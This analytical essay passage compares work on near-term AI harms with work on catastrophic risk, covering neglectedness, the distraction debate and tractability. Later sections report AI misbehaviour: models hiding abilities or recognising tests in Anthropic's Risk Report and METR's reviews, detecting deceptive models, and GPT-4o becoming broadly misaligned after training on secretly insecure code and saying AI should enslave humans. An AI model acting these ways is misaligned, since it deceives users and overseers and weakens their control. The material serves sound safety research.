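Near-term harms may be less important than catastrophe and still be very important. Suppose they make everyone's remaining life a tenth of a percent worse. Across 8 billion people with 40 years left, that adds up to a loss of 320 million years of healthy life, as much as if 8 million people died 40 years early. A 1 percent risk of extinction would be ten times as important. But if an extra year of work would reduce near-term harms by a percentage more than ten times as large as it would reduce extinction risk, a researcher who wanted to do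 the most good for people now alive should spend the year on near-term harms.

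## Neglectedness: who already works on these harms, and whether the two concerns compete

In the invented comparison of two problems, 1,100 people work on catastrophic risk and 5,000 on biased triage. The 1,100 matches a real count of people working in AI safety in 2025, but nobody seems to have made a similar count for near-term harms. Claims that one concern is much more neglected than the other therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as published papers, grants, and what companies have reason to do anyway.

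### People

The 2025 count was based on a search for organisations working on AI safety and guesses at each one's full-time staff from its website, staff profiles and publications. The total was about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work, compared with 400 altogether in 2022. Technical staff had grown by about 21 percent a year. At that rate there would be roughly 730 of them by autumn 2026, but there doesn't seem to be a newer count.

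The total misses people who do safety research without calling it that, such as a university researcher who splits her time evenly between alignment methods and ordinary language models. It includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, which some readers thought was too few, and it leaves out many Chinese groups. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). One reader noticed that the new count also raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

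But the count also includes people who mostly study near-term harms. It lists 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute and 15 at the AI Now Institute, both known mainly for research on how existing systems affect people. Many of the technical researchers work on the reliability of current models. So the number of people working mainly on catastrophic risk could be higher or lower than 1,100.

More people want to join the field than it can easily absorb. Its research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Yet METR, an evaluation group with only 35 staff, struggles to hire even with salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money it needed but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). The shortage seems to be of experienced researchers,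 so a student and a senior engineer could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same head count about how much each would add.

### Papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to select the papers that were mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 had only safety keywords and were counted as purely safety, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and were counted as purely ethics, and 609 had both.

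On this measure the two fields are almost the same size. But the safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", while the ethics keywords include "AI regulation" and "misinformation". So a paper on explaining a hospital's risk scores could count as purely safety, and one on regulating dangerous models as purely ethics. In a test, the keywords alone had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore added the language model, but they still used the keywords to divide the papers at the end.

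The choice of conferences probably favours ethics. The ethics conferences FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own on that scale and much of its research appears only online. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* doesn't confirm the result, although it also has nearly equal collections, with 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. This is because its ethics papers are everything that FAccT and AIES published, while its safety papers come from an earlier review and a chosen list of laboratories and researchers.

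Not all safety papers are about catastrophe, either. If the 1.3 percent share in *Whose Safety?* applied to Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, fewer than 40 of them would be about catastrophe. That is surely too low, but a higher estimate would still leave far more papers on ordinary failures. The paper counts therefore undermine the claim that AI ethics is much more crowded than AI safety, but not the claim that catastrophic risk gets less study than near-term harms.

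These studies also show that how neglected a field appears depends greatly on what is counted. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers were all purely about safety, about sixteen times the number of full-time technical workers in the 2025 count. Many of these authors are probably students who wrote one paper and moved on.

### Money and official attention

The Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on near-term harms, without saying over how many years. Single grants are much smaller, such as the $1.33 million over three years that the Ford Foundation gave in August 2023 to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

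None of these figures is annual spending, so they allow only a rough comparison. Safety funding may also be unusually unstable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists among the sources of this funding employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and suspects that the two donors' wealth also depends heavily on AI. If AI companies lost 80 percent of their value, AI safety could become much more neglected within a year or two. A commenter replied that money for safety might also be worth much less in that case.

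Philanthropy pays for only part of the work on near-term harms. Companies employ people to reduce errors and block abusive requests, and regulators investigate products that hurt customers. No public total seems to exist for what companies or regulators spend on this work, and it would be hard to calculate, since the money OpenAI spends making ChatGPT more accurate both reduces a near-term harm and improves its product.

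The evidence about what officials pay attention to is better. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44 percent of the reports it examined from American state AI committees discussed misinformation, while 13 percent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None addressed AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human ones, a subject that appeared in 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison. States may leave such risks to the federal government, which has shown more interest in them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the federal Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

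### When the maker has little reason to fix the product

Casper's first commenter suggested a test that doesn't require counting the people already working on these harms. He thought near-term work was most justified when a product is very widely used and its maker has little incentive to fix it. Wide use makes the harm larger, and with a weak incentive the problem will probably remain unless outsiders act.

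His main example was recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a person's feed. They fit the test very well. Billions of people use them, and the companies that run them mostly earn money from advertising, which brings in more when people stay longer. A feed that makes a teenager miserable but keeps her scrolling costs the company nothing in the short run. Casper wrote that good recommender systems would need to infer what people truly want, as distinct from what they seem to want. But if users truly wanted to spend less time on an app, the company would have an obvious financial reason not to act on that.

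Hiring tools fit less well. The maker sells to employers, who want good applicants and don't want to lose a discrimination case, so it has some reason to remove bias. But a rejected woman seldom learns why she was rejected, and an employer can't complain about good candidates it never saw. The incentive is strong only if somebody tests the tool. Since fairness researchers already know many ways to reduce bias, a newcomer might do more good by checking which tools are biased than by inventing another method.

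Factual errors in chatbots are mostly not neglected, although hundreds of millions of people encounter them. Companies compete on accuracy, and a programmer who keeps getting wrong answers will switch to a rival. A safety researcher who worked on ordinary errors would be joining some of the best-paid engineers in the world. Competition gives companies less reason to fix errors that users can't detect or happen to like. A patient whom ChatGPT Health wrongly tells to stay at home may never learn that the advice was wrong, and some GPT-4o users gave flattering responses a thumbs-up.

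Companion apps, which offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner, have a more personal version of the problem with recommender systems, because their makers profit when users become attached. Fewer people use these apps than use ChatGPT, but many people use ordinary chatbots for company. The incentives may be changing, because in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that they followed the approach New Mexico took against Meta. If makers have to pay for such harm, they will have more reason to prevent it themselves, and outside work will be less necessary.

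But a company with no incentive to fix a problem also has no incentive to use somebody else's fix. A researcher who designs a healthier feed may find no large company willing to adopt it. For the problems that pass the test most easily, evidence that helps a court or a regulator may be worth more than a new technical method.

Catastrophic risk also passes the test. A company that releases a powerful model before its rivals gets most of the profit, while everyone shares the danger, and no court could make it pay damages for human extinction. The test is a good way to choose among near-term problems, but it doesn't rank them above catastrophic risk. Casper accepted it and added that preventing scary autonomous weapons was probably at least as important as fixing recommender systems.

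### The distraction argument

Some AI ethics researchers think that concern about existential risk is itself a cause of neglect. Their argument goes something like this:

1. Attention, money and talent for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Existential risk uses up some that near-term harms would otherwise get.
3. They would do more good if they went to near-term harms.
4. Therefore people should give existential risk less attention.

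Roytburg and Miller describe the result as "deferred justice", in which people who are already suffering have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises the editorial. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee similarly warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

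Häggström thinks the second premise may be false. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on near-term harms. If the total is fixed and articles on extinction rise to 50, only 50 remain for near-term harms. But articles on extinction might make editors more interested in AI generally. If the total rose to 150, near-term harms would get 100 articles, more than before. Similarly, people seldom claim that complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption, since hearing about one may make someone readier to believe the other.

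Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, had expected the two sides to accuse each other of distraction about equally, but he found that the demands to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. People in AI safety have complained too. A comment on the 2025 blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that small modern issues had derailed efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

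The third premise depends on how large the existential risk is. If it is zero, as some critics believe, all the money spent on it is wasted. If it is several percent, moving a grant from research on bias to research on extinction risk might be a good decision, even though it leaves less for bias. Calling the move a distraction assumes it was a bad decision. But someone who accepts the third premise still needs evidence for the second, that work on existential risk took resources from near-term harms.

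### Experiments and indicators

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

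The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk. "Clear" means the effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
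| The same | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| The same | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the findings "rather definitive" and says that reading about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The second claim is too strong, since the only clear increase was in the first experiment.

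Daniel Friedrich tried something similar in 2023, in a four-week course project. *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* asked students about both kinds of risk and varied which came first. The sample was only 82, according to his summary, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*. Students who worried more about one kind of risk tended to worry more about the other, with a modest correlation of 0.28. Those who thought about AI safety first were somewhat more supportive of policies against AI bias, and neither order reduced concern on any measure. With so few students, the survey could easily have missed a small distraction effect.

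Häggström also cites Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and looked outside surveys for changes in attention to near-term harms. He examined the period after spring 2023, when extinction suddenly became a news story following the release of GPT-4 and two open letters. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Well-known critics of AI gained Twitter followers faster than before, and foundations continued to fund ethics organisations. At the British AI summit in November, by contrast, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation.

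Grunewald also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affects interest in other subjects. He couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for most subjects. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, while interest in copyright seemed to fall by the same amount. But ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI at the time. Grunewald tried to account for this in his statistical model, but acknowledged that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak. His data also stop in 2023, before any slow effect on budgets or careers could have appeared.

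### From opinions to budgets

The distraction argument is about limited money and time, which the experiments leave out. A participant can rate two harms nine out of ten each, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million on both, a new lecturer can't work full-time in two fields, and a legislature has a limited number of days in session. After reading about extinction, people may be as worried about bias as they were before, even while the officials who decide budgets move money away from work on bias.

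*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation, saying that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. There doesn't seem to have been a comparable experiment in 2026, and one on institutions would be hard to run because researchers can't randomly assign which ones read about extinction.

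The evidence on official attention afterwards is mixed. The American state committees wrote a great deal about bias and almost nothing about AI with goals of its own, so existential risk can hardly have crowded out near-term harms there. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD paper that found increasing media coverage of fake media, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs. But Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias in 2025, which looks like the kind of choice critics had predicted, though the institute still works on ordinary crime.

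To show that work on existential risk took money from work on near-term harms, you would also have to know where the money would have gone otherwise. Many donors to AI safety came from effective altruism. If they had never heard of existential risk, they would probably have funded mosquito nets or animal welfare campaigns, not bias audits. Competition for people seems more likely. A computer science student who likes studying the failures of language models could plausibly join either field, and a well-paid safety fellowship might lead them to choose safety.

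Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once supported the distraction argument but later changed his mind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that he was wrong about both public opinion and political coalitions. He pointed to examples since Biden's order in which the safety and ethics sides had benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but he is sceptical of the usual arguments for existential risk, and he changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published.

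Even if the two sides usually help each other, some of their policies conflict. A commenter on Friedrich's summary noted that people worried about extinction have sometimes wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, to slow the race, but that concentrating power this way would make some near-term harms worse. A government that took extinction very seriously might also sacrifice civil liberties in ways that would otherwise be unthinkable. Friedrich replied that competition law and taxes could limit the power of a few large companies. That may work for prices and privacy, but it is less clear that a competition authority could restrain the only company allowed to build the most powerful systems.

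### Whether near-term work wins allies

Casper's third reason for near-term work also rests on the possibility that the two sides help each other. He argued that they share too many opponents not to be allies, and that more friends would give safety researchers more influence over research and politics. He saw "virtually no downside" to being more popular.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum saw a conflict between the two concerns. This reader thought that safety researchers most need to influence the people building AI, and that many of those people regard near-term campaigners as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". Safety researchers who kept their distance from the campaigners could become the developers' trusted colleagues. Another reader replied that many developers already care about some safety and ethics concerns, and that people in research labs often regard this sort of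 positioning as vaguely dishonest. The second reader thought researchers should agree with good work and disagree with bad work, whichever camp it comes from. The first reader accepted this, but expected honest assessments of research on bias to please developers and alienate the people who did the research.

Both readers were describing their own impressions of developers. A deep learning researcher in the same thread thought instead that the safety community's dismissiveness toward near-term work puts researchers off. Developers now seem willing to hear about catastrophe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it, according to 金融界. The letter makes it less likely that safety researchers need to avoid near-term work for developers to listen to them, but it doesn't show what the signers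 think of people who study bias.

Talking about near-term harms seems to help with the wider public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They conclude that concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement. But campaigners can talk about lost jobs without safety researchers changing what they study. Casper's argument holds only if research on near-term harms, or at least visible respect for that research, wins allies.

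The effect on politicians may depend on who is in power. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that in Washington the association with AI ethics had damaged the case for preventing extinction. The Trump administration had come to strongly dislike the word "safety", although officials would often listen to the case once someone explained it. The Super Intelligence Force's report fits that account, since it covers the control of models but not bias. Under Biden, the same association was probably an advantage. A researcher who chose near-term work mainly to gain political allies might therefore find, after an election, that those allies were no longer in power.

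There is little sign of an alliance in the research itself. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among people with more than one paper, and report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the overall figure rose to 90.7 percent, so a fairly small group of people provides many of the links between the fields.

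Other results in the study make the divide look less severe. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both lists, and it isn't clear how the study counted collaborations between these mixed authors when it calculated the 83.1 percent. The study also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person had written a paper with the next. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. This was below the 21.5 percent expected by chance but above the 15 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

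Low rates of collaboration could mean that an alliance is unrealistic, or that nobody has tried very hard. One of Casper's readers gave an example that suggests the latter. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had tried to stop a language model from describing physical injuries, a problem that academics outside the safety community had also been studying. The two groups had different motives, but they could have written a paper together without agreeing about extinction risk.

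## Tractability: what the work achieves and whether it carries over to later systems

Even an important, neglected problem is a poor choice if more work on it would achieve nothing. Work on near-term harms can reduce the harms themselves and, according to Casper's second reason, teach researchers things they will need when AI systems become more dangerous.

### What near-term work has achieved

One of the clearest successes is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people in photographs as men or women. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The test used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but about 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned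 women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the same companies again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two that the original audit had left out.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Within seven months, all three companies in the original audit had released improved versions. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not included, performed about as badly as those three had before it. This suggests that the audit caused much of the improvement, since general progress in the technology would have helped all five companies. However, the companies knew which photographs the auditors used, so the gains on other photographs may have been smaller. Some critics also doubted that more accurate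 face analysis was an improvement, because police could use it for surveillance.

Still, the audit achieved a lot with very few resources, partly because these programs did one narrow job with a known right answer. Bias in language models is harder to remove for good. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked several leading models which job applicants to interview. Earlier tests had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what most people worry about.

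Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns for race and sex in the models' internal activity and cancelled them out while the models ran. This kept the difference below 2.5 percent in every test. So the problem looks tractable, but simple tests alone would have been misleading, because the easy fix passed them and failed in realistic ones.

### When fairness goals conflict

Some fairness problems have no complete technical solution. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that sold it replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were roughly right. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate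 impact* (2017) showed why a score that means the same chance of reoffending for both groups will usually wrongly rate one group as higher-risk more often than the other.

Her result connects four quantities. The share of a group that has the outcome, here reoffending, is p. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of the program's warnings that are right. The false negative rate, or FNR, is the share of reoffenders it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but get a warning anyway. They are related like this:

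False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The program correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, and for each of them it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV other people. Dividing the number of people wrongly flagged by the number who don't reoffend gives the formula for the false positive rate. Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 defendants.

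| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong warnings | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, 80 percent of the program's warnings are right, and it misses the same share of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 percent of the people in group A who would not reoffend, compared with 5 percent in group B. To lower group A's rate to 5 percent, the program could wrongly flag only 25 people there. If 80 percent of its warnings still had to be right, it could then correctly flag only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders. The program could instead raise group B's rate to 20 percent by wrongly flagging 160 people there, but then half the warnings in group B would be wrong.

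A more accurate program would shrink the gap, and a perfect one would close it. The conflict also disappears if the two groups reoffend at the same rate, so a government could reduce it by changing the conditions that lead people into crime. Until then, somebody has to decide whether it is worse to detain a harmless person or release a dangerous one, and whether equal treatment means equal error rates or warnings that are equally likely to be right for both groups. Engineers have no special authority over these choices. Tractability is also hard to estimate, because people who disagree about what counts as a solution can't agree on how much of the problem a project has solved.

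Researchers can make progress on some errors without settling what fairness is. Microsoft improved its results for darker-skinned women without making them worse for anyone else, and the hospital algorithm's error was that it predicted the wrong thing.

### Progress that is harder to see

Researchers can't run repeated tests of whether their work prevents a catastrophe. If AI causes no catastrophe in the next ten years, safety research may have prevented one, there may never have been much danger, or one may still come later. Researchers therefore have to judge progress by arguments that existing systems are safe enough.

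One of the most detailed arguments of this kind is the August *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It assesses the risk that Anthropic's models will cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The report claims that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment running through everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also claims that monitoring and other restrictions would probably stop less pervasive misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

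Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

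A low risk rating is therefore poor evidence that alignment research is succeeding. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, they may become dangerous as they improve, however much work has gone into aligning them. An earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar weakness. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from that model was very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against everyday faults, but weak evidence against faults that would appear only when a model had an unusual opportunity.

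Access was also a problem. Buolamwini and Gebru could test the face programs as any customer could, but Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had to accept that the company could veto publication. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a separate review of whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can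 evidently find weaknesses in a company's argument, which is real progress, but they cannot measure the danger itself in the way that one can measure an error rate falling from 34.5 to 4.1 percent.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing how to audit and verify AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only better at the tests.

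Near-term work therefore has the better record, partly because its results are easier to record. That track record is a good reason to trust estimates of what near-term work will achieve, but it doesn't follow that research on catastrophic risk achieves less.

### The lessons Casper expected

Casper found it "incredibly hard to imagine" that people could make near-term applications of AI go very well without developing tools and policies they could reuse when the stakes were higher. Safe self-driving cars would require better methods for handling unusual situations, and good recommender systems would require better ways to work out what people want. Controlling AI weapons would require national and international law. Addressing discrimination and fake images would require legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek a remedy. He also welcomed the bureaucracy this would create, since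 it might stop companies from releasing risky systems.

Christiano doubted most of these examples. The preferences that matter in his research are very simple. Another commenter gave two examples, not being killed and keeping the power to make decisions. A system hardly needs a subtle understanding of people to respect those. Christiano also thought the right rules for catastrophic risk would be extremely different from those for discrimination or autonomous weapons, though lawmakers might be able to reuse a few.

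Casper and Christiano argued longest about anomaly detection. Casper asked why a tool that worked on a superintelligence wouldn't be useful for a self-driving car. Christiano replied that cars were unlikely to have either of the problems his group wanted to catch. Engineers can test whether a car's software reports what is true or only what a human would say by comparing its report with the correct answer. If it reports an empty road, for example, they can check the recording for a cyclist it missed. But a very advanced system might propose a plan whose consequences nobody can check, including one that would fool people permanently.

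A self-driving car that hits a cyclist fails because its software doesn't recognise cyclists well enough. It hasn't hidden this fault during tests, and it would fail in the same way if the engineers were watching.

Casper answered that any misaligned model has some inputs that will make it do bad things, and he struggled to think of a tool that could find such hidden faults but not ordinary ones. A commenter suggested a lie detector for language models, which would be little use for a self-driving car because an unsafe car isn't hiding an ability to drive safely. Casper pointed out that the underlying method was more general. Researchers show a model pairs of contrasting statements, such as a claim and its denial, and look for a pattern in its internal activity that consistently distinguishes them. They could look for other patterns in the same way. Casper and the commenter eventually agreed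 that research that makes such methods work better in general would help with cars, while research that adapts them to detecting lies might not.

This exchange supports Casper's second reason less than it seems to. He argued that tools for catching deceptive models would also work on cars, but his second reason depends on the converse, that work on cars will produce tools for catching deceptive models. Tools that can detect deliberate deception will probably also detect unintended failures, but years of work on unintended failures may not produce tools that can detect deception.

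Christiano accepted that one kind of work plausibly helps with both current and later systems. In this work, researchers deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, then train it to handle them. They can do this with a self-driving car or a chatbot, and might want to do it with a much more powerful system.

The argument has also changed since 2022. Christiano's group took a very theoretical approach because it feared that researchers could not study these problems in real systems until shortly before the problems became catastrophic. Anthropic now has to account for models that can detect its tests. Researchers can study that behaviour in current language models and no longer need cars as a substitute. This weakens the case for learning from cars but strengthens the case for studying the chatbots and agents that people already use.

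### Critch's ratings

Andrew Critch, a researcher who works on existential risk from AI, took another view of what carries over. In a 2020 post he rated ten areas of research by how much further work in them would help existential safety, by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks as bad as human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective. These are seven of them, out of ten, with his estimates of how neglected each area was in 2020 and would be in 2030:

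| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (using algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |

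Fairness does well because of what Critch called governance demands, the social and political pressure on companies to make AI have some effects and avoid others. Legislators are reluctant to require what looks technically impossible. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if a method for meeting it is ten years away, but this becomes harder once researchers have published a method that works. Critch thought fairness research had made one such demand look reasonable, and so had strengthened the idea that society may govern AI at all.

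He gave robustness a very low score because companies need it to sell products and will pay for it themselves. He thought extra work on it mostly lets them release AI sooner, which leaves less time to agree on rules. He took the same view of alignment.

Critch and Christiano therefore disagree about nearly all of this work, except the work on cars. Christiano expected little from rules about discrimination, while Critch thought research that supports such rules was among the most useful that computer scientists could do. Some evidence supports each view. Obermeyer's team showed that bias in hospitals' decision tools could be reduced, and a federal rule later prohibited discrimination in such tools, as Critch might have predicted. The lack of overlap between the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and California's SB 1047 supports Christiano's view.

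Critch's argument also seems to apply to alignment. If researchers find a reliable way to stop a system from doing things that nobody wants, a government can require companies to use it. Critch may still be right that alignment speeds up deployment. But without alignment research, a company in a race might deploy a badly aligned system anyway, and the lack of research would then have made things worse.

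### Shared causes

Another argument for carry-over is that near-term harms and extinction would come from the same causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), in the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, name two: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them without enough testing while few people hold the companies accountable. The hospital algorithm is an example of the first cause. For the second, they cite the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to save effort and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Many of those families ended up in poverty.

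Brauner and Chan suggest four remedies that would help with both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social effects. They note that audits have already exposed bias in face recognition and could later reveal that a system was evading human control.

But solving one problem may not solve another that has the same cause. Replacing cost with illness in the hospital's formula helped patients a great deal, but it wouldn't help anyone design a system that behaves as intended when nobody can say what to measure. Brauner and Chan's remedies address the causes more directly, so they have a better chance of carrying over to later systems. However, they are mostly measures for governments to take, while many researchers who work on a near-term harm are fixing a particular system.

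Auditing institutions will probably carry over to later systems better than auditing techniques. A government that requires independent tests of hiring software would have laws, inspectors and some experience of companies that try to avoid testing, but its inspectors would still not know how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested.

### Narrow faults that spread

An experiment from 2025 suggests a closer connection between ordinary faults and dangerous ones. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, and on a selected set of these it gave bad answers about 20 percent of the time. For example, it recommended dangerous things to people who were bored and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original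 model almost never gave such answers.

They also trained a model on similar insecure code, but with requests in which the user said the code was for a computer security class. That model didn't start misbehaving elsewhere, so the security holes can't have been the whole cause. A natural explanation is that the first model learned something general from secretly harming the user, while the second learned from helping the user.

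Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour spreads broadly but unevenly. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried several training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

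These results support Casper in one respect. Insecure code is clearly a near-term harm, and a safety researcher who dismissed it as a product defect would have missed something important about how models generalise. But the researchers created the fault on purpose, and most near-term faults have not turned out to spread to other behaviour like this. It also doesn't follow that repairing an ordinary fault will make a model better behaved in general. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model that had gone wrong in this way, but reversing the damage from narrow training is much easier than making a normal model safer.

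### Problems that solve themselves

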